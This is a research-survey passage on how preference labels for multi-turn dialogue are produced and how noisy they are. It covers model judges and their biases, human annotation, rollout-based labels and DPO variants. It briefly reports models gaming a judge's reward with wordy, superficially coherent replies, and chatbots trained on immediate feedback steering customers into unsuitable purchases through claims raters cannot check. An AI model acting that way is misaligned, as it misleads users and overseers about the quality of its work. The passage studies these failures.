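A model judge may have no clear verdict to match in the middle of a conversation. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for support in a crisis, found 91.2% agreement between its grading of final replies and clinicians' grading against the same criteria. But when clinicians labelled individual turns, they agreed with one another little more than chance would produce (a kappa of about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis.

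A judge that agrees closely with people can still miss how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model may replace human annotators. At least three people label 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as that person does, with a small allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed. But if the annotators saw only the next turn, a judge could pass by preferring the same replies they did, even if other replies led to better outcomes. Testing whether a judge accounts for those outcomes would require annotators who had seen how the conversations ended.

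### Order and length

Judges also respond to features that should not matter, and their verdicts vary a little even when the input is identical. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on each of 80 comparisons and measured flip rates of about 3% for one and 6% to 8% for the other.

Swapping the order of the replies can change far more verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, the swap changed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts. Other judges are much steadier. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average position bias of only 0.020 for three Anthropic models. The direction of the bias also varies. Two of the judges that Züfle and colleagues tested on conversations between strangers picked the first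 conversation about 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the study of first messages, picked the second reply more than 60% of the time.

Judging each pair in both orders mainly helps identify unreliable labels. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap. Where the verdict changed, they agreed on 47% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested combining the two orders for 18 judges on 1,850 pairs, and only one judge became significantly more accurate. Swapping the order also doesn't reveal a preference for complete-looking answers, because that preference favours the same answer in either position.

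Scoring each reply separately removes the order effect and sometimes improves accuracy greatly. Züfle and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to tell very successful conversations from unsuccessful ones. It was right in 55.0% of pairs when it compared the two transcripts directly and 94.3% when it scored each one separately.

A judge may also recognise its own writing. GPT-5.5 ranked second in the RankJudge test on conversations it had generated, and seventh on those Claude Opus 4.7 had generated. This risk is greater when different models wrote the two replies than when one model wrote both.

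The direction of length bias also varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by padding some answers without improving them and cutting others short. Three judges favoured the padded answers, while Claude slightly disfavoured them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics problems. An older model identified the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. Four others did better when the correct solution was concise. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* had almost no length bias, though the paper used a single prompt and warns against generalising.

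Length is sometimes useful evidence. Picking the longer transcript was right for 83.2% of the clearest pairs in the recorded conversations between strangers, but shorter transcripts were better in the flight conversations. A judge with a fixed preference about length would be more accurate in one setting and less accurate in the other.

For the flight pair, a judge's bias toward complete answers is a bigger problem than its bias toward long ones. In the *Judging the Judges* experiment, even the judge that disliked padding chose the full answer over the shortened one 96% of the time. That is the right choice when someone has cut an answer short, but a clarifying question can look much like a shortened answer. Correcting a judge for length would not remove this bias toward completeness.

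Training can amplify such preferences. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a judge's score as the reward for models learning to write what a person would say next. The scores rose steadily, but the models did not get better at predicting real dialogue. They had learned to write wordy, superficially coherent replies, which earned high scores from the judge.

### Asking the judge for a forecast

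A developer can ask the judge to predict how each conversation would end and compare the predictions, instead of grading the turn. This requires no user simulator or continuation policy. If the predictions are good, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the judge picks B.

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations where two characters pursue private goals. At each turn, the model wrote a strategy of 20 to 50 words and then a reply that followed it. For the "predicted outcome reward", Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the dialogue so far, the speaker's goal and eight candidate strategies. For each strategy, it briefly predicted how the conversation would continue and end, and scored the predicted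 ending from 0 (failure, or the opposite of the goal) to 5 (complete success). It then subtracted one or two points for each side effect, such as a leaked secret, a damaged relationship or behaviour out of character.

The researchers removed six rewards one at a time, including this one. Without it, the average goal score fell from 7.63 to 7.20 out of 10, and scores for the characters' relationship and for overall performance also fell more than when any other reward was removed. Removing the reward for actual progress lowered the goal score almost as much, to 7.21.

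The result supports the reward, but it is weaker evidence for forecasting, because the experiment removed the whole score and did not test a judge that graded the same strategies without predicting anything. Such a judge might have helped just as much. The forecasts were also about strategies, and two replies that follow the same strategy can differ in ways that matter. The scores may also be noisy. When the researchers changed a space, a punctuation mark or a single word in a dialogue, the evaluator's 0-to-10 ratings of progress towards the goal had variances of up to 0.6, or a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points.

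To predict the outcomes of the flight pair, the judge has to estimate how often A's guess is right, how many customers notice a wrong booking, and how many give up when asked a question. A user simulator acts out the same customer behaviour, so a model that assumes customers are too patient may make the same mistake whether it is judging or simulating.

Direct tests of forecasting give mixed results. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), on crisis counselling, trained a model to predict how a conversation would turn out, and the model reached 73% accuracy. The paper then applied the model to ten simulated versions of the next message to find moments when the outcome depended heavily on what came next. A developer could use the same method to compare two replies, although the 73% measures predictions about separate conversations.

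*TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains will fail. A forecaster's score is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a conversation that fails than to one that succeeds, so guessing scores 0.5. Three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.49 and 0.53, whether or not the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. A model trained for the task scored 0.741 with an accurate record of what the user had asked for, and 0.617 when another model produced that record.

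Much larger models may forecast better, but forecasting is harder early in a conversation. With the accurate record, the trained model scored 0.666 after a quarter of the conversation and 0.811 after three quarters. Clarifying questions tend to come near the start, so a forecasting judge would have to estimate their value when its predictions are least reliable.

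## What do human annotators contribute?

Like a forecasting judge, a person who labels the flight pair has to guess how each conversation would end, unless the procedure lets them find out. Researchers use "human labelling" for three tasks, which differ mainly in what the annotator knows when choosing.

### Three annotation tasks

In the first task, the annotator reads the prefix and two possible next replies and picks one, which gives a turn-only label. An annotator who also wrote the customer's messages knows which booking they meant and can tell immediately whether reply A guessed correctly, but an outside annotator can't. Neither annotator has seen what the assistant would do with an answer to reply B's question.

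In the second task, the annotator continues both branches before choosing, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for clarifying questions. For the flight pair, the annotator would name the booking and see whether the assistant changed the right one. A person replaces the user simulator, but there is still only one rollout per branch, so the better reply can lose by chance. The first continuation may also affect the second. An annotator who has just answered a question about which booking they meant may be quicker to notice that reply A assumed one.

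In the third task, the annotator compares two finished conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues for this kind of comparison, although a model supplied the preferences in its own experiment. It gives the example of a seller's high opening price, which may look like a mistake in isolation and still be part of a good strategy. The annotator doesn't have to predict how the conversation will go, but may not know which turn caused the result. If the two conversations share a prefix and the same assistant wrote everything after the divergent turn, the comparison gives an outcome label scored by a person.

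*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of having crowdworkers evaluate chatbots, including the first and third tasks. Choosing turn by turn worked well when one model's replies clearly suited the context better. Comparing whole dialogues worked best when differences appeared only after several turns. One turn-level question was "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?", which requires the annotator to make a forecast. The experiment tested how well each task detects the better model, so it doesn't show how often an individual label is right.

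### The 2022 protocol and later practice

In the best-known example of the first task, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chose between two replies at each turn and continued the conversation from their choice. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, so those conversations tended to get worse. The researchers later advised others to let conversations improve instead. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

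Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. The researchers selected them for the quality of their writing, not for how often their labels agreed with other people's. At one stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Such links make a reply look more complete, and users discover the problem only when they click.

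Later projects changed different parts of this protocol. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but used model feedback for harmlessness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected opinions on each pair from several outsiders. For *InterMT* (2025), which covers conversations that mix text and images, crowdworkers rated single turns on four qualities, then the full conversation on five, and finally gave a preference based on those scores.

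Wang, Guo and colleagues collected the satisfaction ratings used to test model judges in the previous section. They had 115 participants rate every assistant reply in their own conversations after finishing them, which produced 8,060 rated replies from 1,833 conversations. These raters knew what they had wanted and how the conversation ended, but they had no alternative replies to compare, so their ratings don't form preference pairs.

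### Agreement between annotators

Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the crowdworkers' comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Guessing would give 50%. The largest preference model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Part of the disagreement was therefore probably noise, which averages out when a model learns from many labels.

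Annotators do not necessarily agree more when they see the whole conversation. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of finished dialogues. They gave the same verdict on 47.4% of pairs counting ties, and on 65.1% excluding them. Excluding ties, two model judges agreed with individual annotators 76.3% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other. This can happen if people share a preference but apply it inconsistently, while the model judges apply a similar preference more consistently.

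Agreement between annotators also depends on what they are asked. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tried several ways of asking whether a reply was a reasonable continuation of a dialogue. Annotators in a pilot study struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable. Labelling a preference pair requires such a ranking, and if both replies are acceptable, the label may be close to random.

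People can agree closely on a narrower question, such as how to rate a single reply. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), three annotators rated individual replies, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.94. Their average rating correlated at 0.76 with the satisfaction users reported for the same replies. When annotators instead rated the interaction up to that point, agreement between them fell to 0.20 and the correlation with users' ratings fell to 0.32. High agreement on single replies doesn't make the labels accurate about outcomes.

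### Turn ratings and conversation ratings

A lack of foresight would matter less if good turns reliably made good conversations. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, tested this connection on 40 dialogues where one person recommended films to another. Five crowdworkers rated three replies in each dialogue, seeing the user's next message each time, and then rated the whole dialogue. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.56 with the replies' average relevance and 0.36 with their average interestingness. The same workers gave both ratings, which probably raised the correlations.

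The last recommendation affected the overall rating more than earlier ones did. Workers still gave a satisfactory rating to 64% of the dialogues they considered inefficient, meaning those with no suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges. An annotator who marks down reply B for using up a turn may therefore be penalising something that hardly matters if the flight gets changed.

Turn ratings correlate much less with conversation ratings when outsiders rate the turns and users rate the conversation. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) used 687 voice conversations between a chatbot and users of Amazon's Alexa. Experienced annotators marked each reply as appropriate or not and also rated the whole conversation. The average of their turn labels correlated at 0.50 with their own overall ratings, but at only 0.16 with the users' ratings. An automatic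 measure of how positive the users sounded correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings. The annotators read transcripts, so they missed the tone of voice, and they could reread earlier turns that a user might have forgotten.

A simple average may understate how well turn ratings can predict the overall rating. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) also found that later turns have more effect on the overall rating. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on 3,129 Alexa dialogues, with expert ratings for 20,167 turns and users' ratings for the dialogues. The model learned how much weight to give each turn, and its predictions correlated with users' ratings at up to 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier kind of model. It also used the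 text of the conversation, so the improvement can't be attributed to the turn weights alone.

None of these correlations directly measures the accuracy of a preference label. They compare different conversations, some of which are easy whatever the assistant writes. Easy conversations get higher turn ratings and higher overall ratings, which raises the correlation, while noise in the ratings lowers it. A direct test would have people rate two replies to the same prefix, then check whether the higher-rated reply led to the better conversation.

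### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies what changes when raters learn the consequences of a conversation before they judge it. It argues that a rater's forecast is uncertain and that the assistant can also influence it. If a shop's chatbot claims that a television has 8K resolution, the rater expects a good purchase, and training on that rating rewards the claim whether or not it is true. If the rater instead sees an outcome that a simulator produced without relying on the chatbot's claims, a false claim can't make that outcome look better, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

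No people helped produce the training labels. Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who wanted the cheapest product with a feature it needed. The simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and chose the shop with the better service. Only the chatbots could see the products' features. In one version of the labels, the customer chose the shop immediately, and in the other it first learned whether its purchase had the required feature, an outcome the same Llama model simulated. Each pair compared two whole conversations instead of two branches of one. The researchers collected 10,000 training pairs for the shopping task and trained smaller Llama models on each version of the labels, using DPO and a reinforcement-learning method.

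In the main study, 200 people each tested one of two DPO-trained chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios. They chose from a few fixed questions, read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret. The utility score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

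| Average result in the human study | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one was leading many of them to unsuitable purchases. This is strong evidence that people can't judge a reply's consequences when the reply is their only source of information. But the experiment was designed to create that situation. An airline customer can often check a booking, and so may discover a wrong guess before the conversation ends.

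The study also doesn't compare human labels given before and after an outcome as training data, because a model supplied both sets. To check that model, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But with so few scenarios, a true agreement rate of only 74% would still produce ten matches out of ten about one time in twenty.

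Hindsight also helps only with consequences the rater sees. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 dishwasher without mentioning a $770 one that also met the requirement. The simulated customer had learned only whether its own purchase was suitable, so the feedback did not reflect the omission.

### Intentions and disagreement

Human annotators bring their own goals, including some that a developer would not have thought of, whereas a user simulator pursues whatever goal is in its instructions. People's satisfaction is also usually what the developer wants to improve. These advantages are largest when annotators label their own conversations about things they actually need. They shrink when an outsider reads a transcript or a paid worker acts out an invented errand, and a small group of prolific workers may cover only a narrow range of needs.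 People are also slow, and an annotator has to hold two conversations to label one pair by continuing both branches.

Because annotators have different goals, some of their disagreement is information about the request. Suppose five annotators all write "I need to move my flight to Friday". Reply A assumes they mean a particular booking, which is right for three of them, and reply B is a question about which booking to change. For simplicity, assume that A succeeds only when it has the right booking, and that B always leads to the right change. The three annotators whose booking A assumes will prefer A because it saves them a turn, and the other two will prefer B. A majority vote therefore selects A, even though A succeeds for 60% of the annotators and B succeeds for all of them.

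Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping each annotator's intended meaning. They used existing datasets in which several people had answered the same question, sometimes interpreting it differently, and simulated one user for each answer. They then ranked each reply by the share of these users who got the answer they expected. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer won, which discourages needless questions. In the flight example, this method picks B by five successes to three.

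Annotators can also prefer different ways of doing the same thing. Wang, Guo and colleagues note that a short recommendation may satisfy a user who likes direct answers and disappoint one who expects detailed steps. If the prefix doesn't show which kind of user is asking, the average over both is a reasonable target. If the user has already asked for brevity, annotators should judge the replies by that request rather than their own taste.

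A vote is still useful against noise, so a developer needs to know whether annotators disagree about a pair because of noise or because they have different intentions in mind. One way to find out is to ask them how they understood the request, or what they meant if they wrote it. If annotators with the same intention in mind choose different replies, taking the majority within that group removes some of the noise. The developer should average the outcomes across groups with different intentions, weighting each group by how common its intention is among real users.

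## How often are labels wrong when two branches are close?

Rollouts of the same branch differ for much the same reasons that annotators disagree. The simulated customers have different bookings in mind, and some of the variation is chance. When two branches have similar success rates, this variation often makes the worse branch score higher. If a program scores each rollout as a success or a failure, we can calculate how often that happens.

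### The chance of a reversed label

Suppose the program runs $m$ independent rollouts of each branch. If a branch has true success rate $p$, its number of successes $S$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(S=s)=\binom{m}{s}p^{s}(1-p)^{m-s}$$

B is the better reply in the flight pair, so the label is wrong when A has more successes:

$$P(S_A>S_B)=\sum_{s=1}^{m}P(S_A=s)\,P(S_B<s)$$

If branches A and B have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and each is simulated eight times, B scores higher in 56.5% of comparisons, A scores higher in 24.5%, and 19% are ties. After ties are dropped, about 30% of the remaining labels are wrong (24.5 out of 81). With one rollout of each branch, 54% of comparisons are ties and 39% of the remaining labels are wrong, so running eight times as many simulations lowers the error rate by only nine percentage points.

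For larger numbers of rollouts, a normal approximation is easier to use. The measured margin is the difference between the two observed success rates. On average it equals the true margin $\delta$, and its variance is the sum of the two branches' variances, $p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)$, divided by $m$. A normal variable is positive 95% of the time if its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Solving for $m$ gives

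$$m=\frac{1.645^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

For the flight pair this is 2.706 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 122 rollouts per branch, so one reliable label takes 244 simulated conversations. The approximation counts half of each tie as correct. It is close even for eight rollouts, where it gives 66.3% and the exact figure is 66.0%.

| True success rates | Flip rate with 8 rollouts per branch, ties dropped | Rollouts per branch for a 95% correct ordering |
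|---|---|---|
| 75% and 45% | 7% | 14 |
| 70% and 60% | 30% | 122 |
| 65% and 60% | 40% | about 500 |

Because the margin is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed. With the very strong continuation policy described earlier, which brought the two success rates to 88% and 90%, labelling would require about 1,300 rollouts per branch.

Balancing the customers' goals slightly reduces the number of rollouts needed. A succeeds 90% of the time when it guesses the right booking and 30% when it guesses wrong, so part of its variance comes from how many customers happen to want each booking. Assigning each booking to exactly half of the rollouts removes that part and lowers the number needed from 122 to about 98.

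### Choosing the best and worst of several replies

Many pipelines generate more than two replies, score them all, and pair the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, as Baruch and colleagues did for their counselling model. This makes the measured margin too large on average, because chance probably raised the highest score and reduced the lowest.

Rollouts can show a large gap between replies that are equally good. Suppose four replies each have a true success rate of 65%, and each gets eight rollouts. On average, the best of the four will score 82% and the worst 48%. A label that prefers one to the other is meaningless, even though this 34-point gap is larger than the true 30-point gap between branches that succeed 75% and 45% of the time.

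A minimum margin gives little protection. If the program keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 25 percentage points, or two successes out of eight, 43% of pairs of identical replies still pass when it writes two replies, and 85% pass when it writes four and pairs the best with the worst. A better check is to choose the pair with one set of rollouts and measure its margin with a fresh set, because the luck that affected the selection doesn't carry over to the new rollouts.

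The same thing can happen when a reward model supplies the scores. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs built by sampling several replies and taking the two that a strong reward model scored furthest apart. Many of these pairs were ambiguous under a second reward model that performed about as well as the first on a standard benchmark.

### What reversed labels do to DPO

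Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the flight pair, and a share $e$ of the labels are reversed. With $d$ again as B's DPO score minus A's, the average loss is

$$L(d)=-(1-e)\log\sigma(d)-e\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(d)-(1-e)$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d)=1-e$, which means

$$d^{*}=\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With eight rollouts and ties dropped, $e$ is about 0.30 and the target is about 0.84. At the target, the 70% of labels that are correct have a weight of 0.30 each and the 30% that are reversed have a weight of 0.70 each, so the two groups cancel.

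The target depends directly on how reliable the labels are, and only indirectly on how much better B is. With 122 rollouts per branch, about 4% of the labels would be wrong and the target would rise to about 3.1, even though the success rates are still 60% and 70%. The target grows without limit as the number of rollouts grows, so a developer who runs more rollouts also makes DPO train the model to prefer B more strongly, perhaps without meaning to.

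A single hard label per pair doesn't show how close the two branches were. The loss on that label has no finite minimum, so training can keep pushing the labelled reply's score further above the other's, even if that reply won by luck. Errors in the labels average out only if the model treats the pairs as similar. A large model trained for several passes can instead learn each pair's label separately, including the wrong ones.

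Deng and colleagues derived a related result for a reward model that is linear in its parameters. Errors in the preferences pull the learned parameters towards zero, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. Selecting pairs with large measured margins pushes the parameters away from zero, partly because fewer of these pairs have reversed labels and partly because their errors tend to point in the same direction as the label, as with the lucky and unlucky replies above. Deng and colleagues treat this inflation as a useful way of offsetting the shrinkage, but the two effects may not be the same size.

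*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also found that DPO handled noise in individual data points fairly well but was vulnerable to reversed labels. To address this, the paper adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts during training.

### Ties and thresholds

The simplest remedy is to discard pairs whose measured margin is small. With two replies per pair and eight rollouts per branch, the 25-point threshold would keep 47% of pairs like the flight pair, and 24% of the labels it kept would still be wrong. It would keep 71% of pairs with true rates of 75% and 45%, and about 3% of those labels would be wrong. The threshold would therefore improve a mixed dataset mostly by removing close pairs, since the labels on the remaining close pairs would be only slightly more reliable than before.

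Ties need a rule even without a threshold. Dropping them favours neither branch. Tossing a coin also favours neither, but it adds errors and lowers the DPO target for the flight pair from 0.84 to 0.66. A third option is to favour one kind of reply, as Zhang and colleagues did by giving ties to the direct answer.

That rule makes sense when two replies are equally successful, because asking a question adds a turn for the customer. With few rollouts, though, most ties don't show that the replies are equally successful. In the flight pair with eight rollouts, giving ties to A would raise its share of the labels from 24.5% to 43.5%. With one rollout, A would get 72% of the labels and DPO would learn to prefer it. Collecting more pairs would only reinforce this wrong preference, because the rule gives every chance tie to A. A safer version would favour the direct answer only when enough rollouts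 show that any difference is too small to justify the extra turn.

Discarding close pairs also loses information. Whether to ask a question is often a close decision, and a model trained only on obvious cases doesn't learn where the boundary is. In the flight example, the developer would want the data to include customers with two bookings, where B is slightly better, and customers with one booking, where A is slightly better.

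A small difference in success rate can matter a great deal when the rare failure is serious. Suppose one reply leads to an irreversible cancellation of the wrong flight in 2% of conversations and the other never does. Eight rollouts of the dangerous branch have an 85% chance of including no cancellation, and it takes 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A rule that discards pairs with close success rates is meant to remove this pair if its threshold is above two percentage points. Penalizing a wrong cancellation much more than an ordinary failure would make the true difference in score large, but the label would reflect it only if a cancellation occurred in the rollouts. It may be better for developers to write such cases by hand or check for the dangerous action directly.

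### Whether close pairs help or harm training

Researchers have tested the effect of close pairs several times since 2025. Their results seem to contradict one another, partly because they measured closeness differently.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between two replies as the difference between the ratings that language models had given them. They divided UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, into three groups by margin and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The model did worse on AlpacaEval when trained on pairs with smaller margins.

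Pang and colleagues trained with DPO on the clearer pairs and then used the 7,387 closest ones for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the chosen reply and ignores the rejected one. On AlpacaEval, this method had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs, and it also beat a version that discarded the close pairs and stopped after DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a model judge, it scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. The result was also sensitive to the threshold for treating pairs as close. When about half of the dataset went to fine-tuning, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

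Imitation can help because it doesn't require a correct ordering. If both replies are good, the model can learn from either. Pang and colleagues also point to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both replies when they are nearly identical. That explanation may not apply to the flight pair, because a set of instructions and a question are very different texts even though their success rates are close. Imitating A after a lucky set of rollouts would also teach the model to guess.

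Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured an example's difficulty by how poorly models trained on other examples predicted its label. They repeatedly split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and recorded its DPO loss on the other half. Dropping the harder half of UltraFeedback raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 24.9%.

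They then tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled. Performance still dropped when they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of another dataset, so they concluded that label errors weren't the main cause. This rules out a group in which most labels are wrong, but it is little evidence of how often close pairs are mislabelled, because if 40% of the labels in a group are wrong, flipping them all leaves 60% wrong.

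Results from models of different sizes are better evidence for their explanation that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If the hard labels were close to random, a larger model should not have benefited from them more than a small one. At least some hard pairs therefore seem to contain information that a larger model can learn.

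Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommended keeping only the hard pairs. They used an already trained model to calculate the chosen reply's DPO score minus the rejected reply's, and kept the 10% of pairs where this difference was lowest. The first pairs selected were therefore those with negative differences, where that model disagreed with the label. DPO on this tenth gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO on the full data for three of four datasets and almost the same rate for the fourth.

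The DPO loss is high exactly when this score difference is small or negative, so Qi and colleagues kept the type of pair that Gao, Li and colleagues removed. The two experiments used different models to measure difficulty and kept different amounts of data, which may explain some of the conflict. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, models trained on a random tenth of the data scored only 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points lower than those trained on the hard tenth. On one dataset, training on the random tenth also beat training on the full data, so part of the gain came from using less data.

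Deng and colleagues instead selected the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the largest margins, which they measured by combining a separate reward model's scores with DPO scores from a small trained model. Training on this subset improved AlpacaEval results by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on the full dataset. The two kinds of margin were only weakly correlated, so a pair that is close by one measure can be clear by the other. Some pairs with a large positive DPO margin had a strongly negative reward-model margin.

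A pair can also be close because each reply is better in a different way, as in the flight pair, where reply A is faster and reply B is more reliable. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) selected the pairs where ratings of separate aspects conflicted least, and training on them worked better than training on all the data. Such a filter would remove many pairs where one reply answers and the other asks a question, even when one led to a clearly better overall outcome.

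None of these experiments measured margins by simulating conversations, so they don't show directly how to treat two branches with similar outcomes. They do give good reason not to train on close pairs with ordinary DPO at full strength, but the evidence for discarding all close pairs is weaker. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made DPO worse on tests of trustworthiness, which a general benchmark like AlpacaEval could miss.

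### Soft labels and losses that allow for flips

A soft label keeps a close pair but records the uncertainty. Instead of marking B as chosen, the program assigns a probability $q$ to B and minimises

$$-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest at $d=\log(q/(1-q))$, so even a single pair now has a finite target. A tie has $q=0.5$, so its target is zero.

The two reasonable ways to choose $q$ behave differently as the number of rollouts grows. The first is to use the probability that B is truly better. If B succeeds in six of eight rollouts and A in five, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, this probability is 0.69. If B is truly better, it approaches 1 with enough rollouts, however small the margin. The second is to convert the margin in success rates into a probability, as Arnesen and colleagues did for debates. Their formula, $\sigma(7(C_1-C_2))$, gives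 0.71 for the same result and approaches about 0.67 with many rollouts if the true margin is ten percentage points. The second method suits a developer who wants slight improvements to produce slight preferences. But with few rollouts the observed margin may be large by luck, so the method works best with a correction for noise and selection.

If the program has recorded only the hard labels, it can still adjust the loss for an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$. Conservative DPO, the simpler version, gives the chosen reply in every pair the same soft label, $q=1-\varepsilon$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) showed that this subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each pair's weight in the gradient. The weight reaches zero at $d=\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ and is negative above that, which stops the model from becoming too confident about any one pair.

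Conservative DPO can overcorrect when labels average out across similar pairs. Suppose 30% of labels are reversed and the developer sets $\varepsilon=0.3$. The reversed labels already reduce the target to 0.84 under ordinary DPO. Conservative DPO lowers it further, to 0.32, because only 58% of the total weight now favours B (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO to remove the effect of the flips instead. If $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ the loss with the replies exchanged, the new loss is

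$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$, this is 1.75 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. When the recorded label is correct 70% of the time, the average weight on the loss for the correct ordering is 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and the average weight on the loss for the wrong ordering is 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, so the average loss is the same as with clean labels.

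In the main experiment, a small model learned to write positive film reviews from labels of which 40% had been deliberately reversed. After 1,000 training steps, a sentiment model gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. For real dialogue preferences, nobody knows the true flip rate, but 0.1 worked best of the several values tested. Robust DPO then improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

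The review experiment is a favourable test because the researchers removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, then reversed labels among the rest at a uniform rate. Simulation with eight rollouts instead gives a flip rate of 7% for a wide margin and 40% for a narrow one, so a single $\varepsilon$ is too high for some pairs and too low for others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most annotation noise, but the flight pair is well outside that range. The correction fails at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

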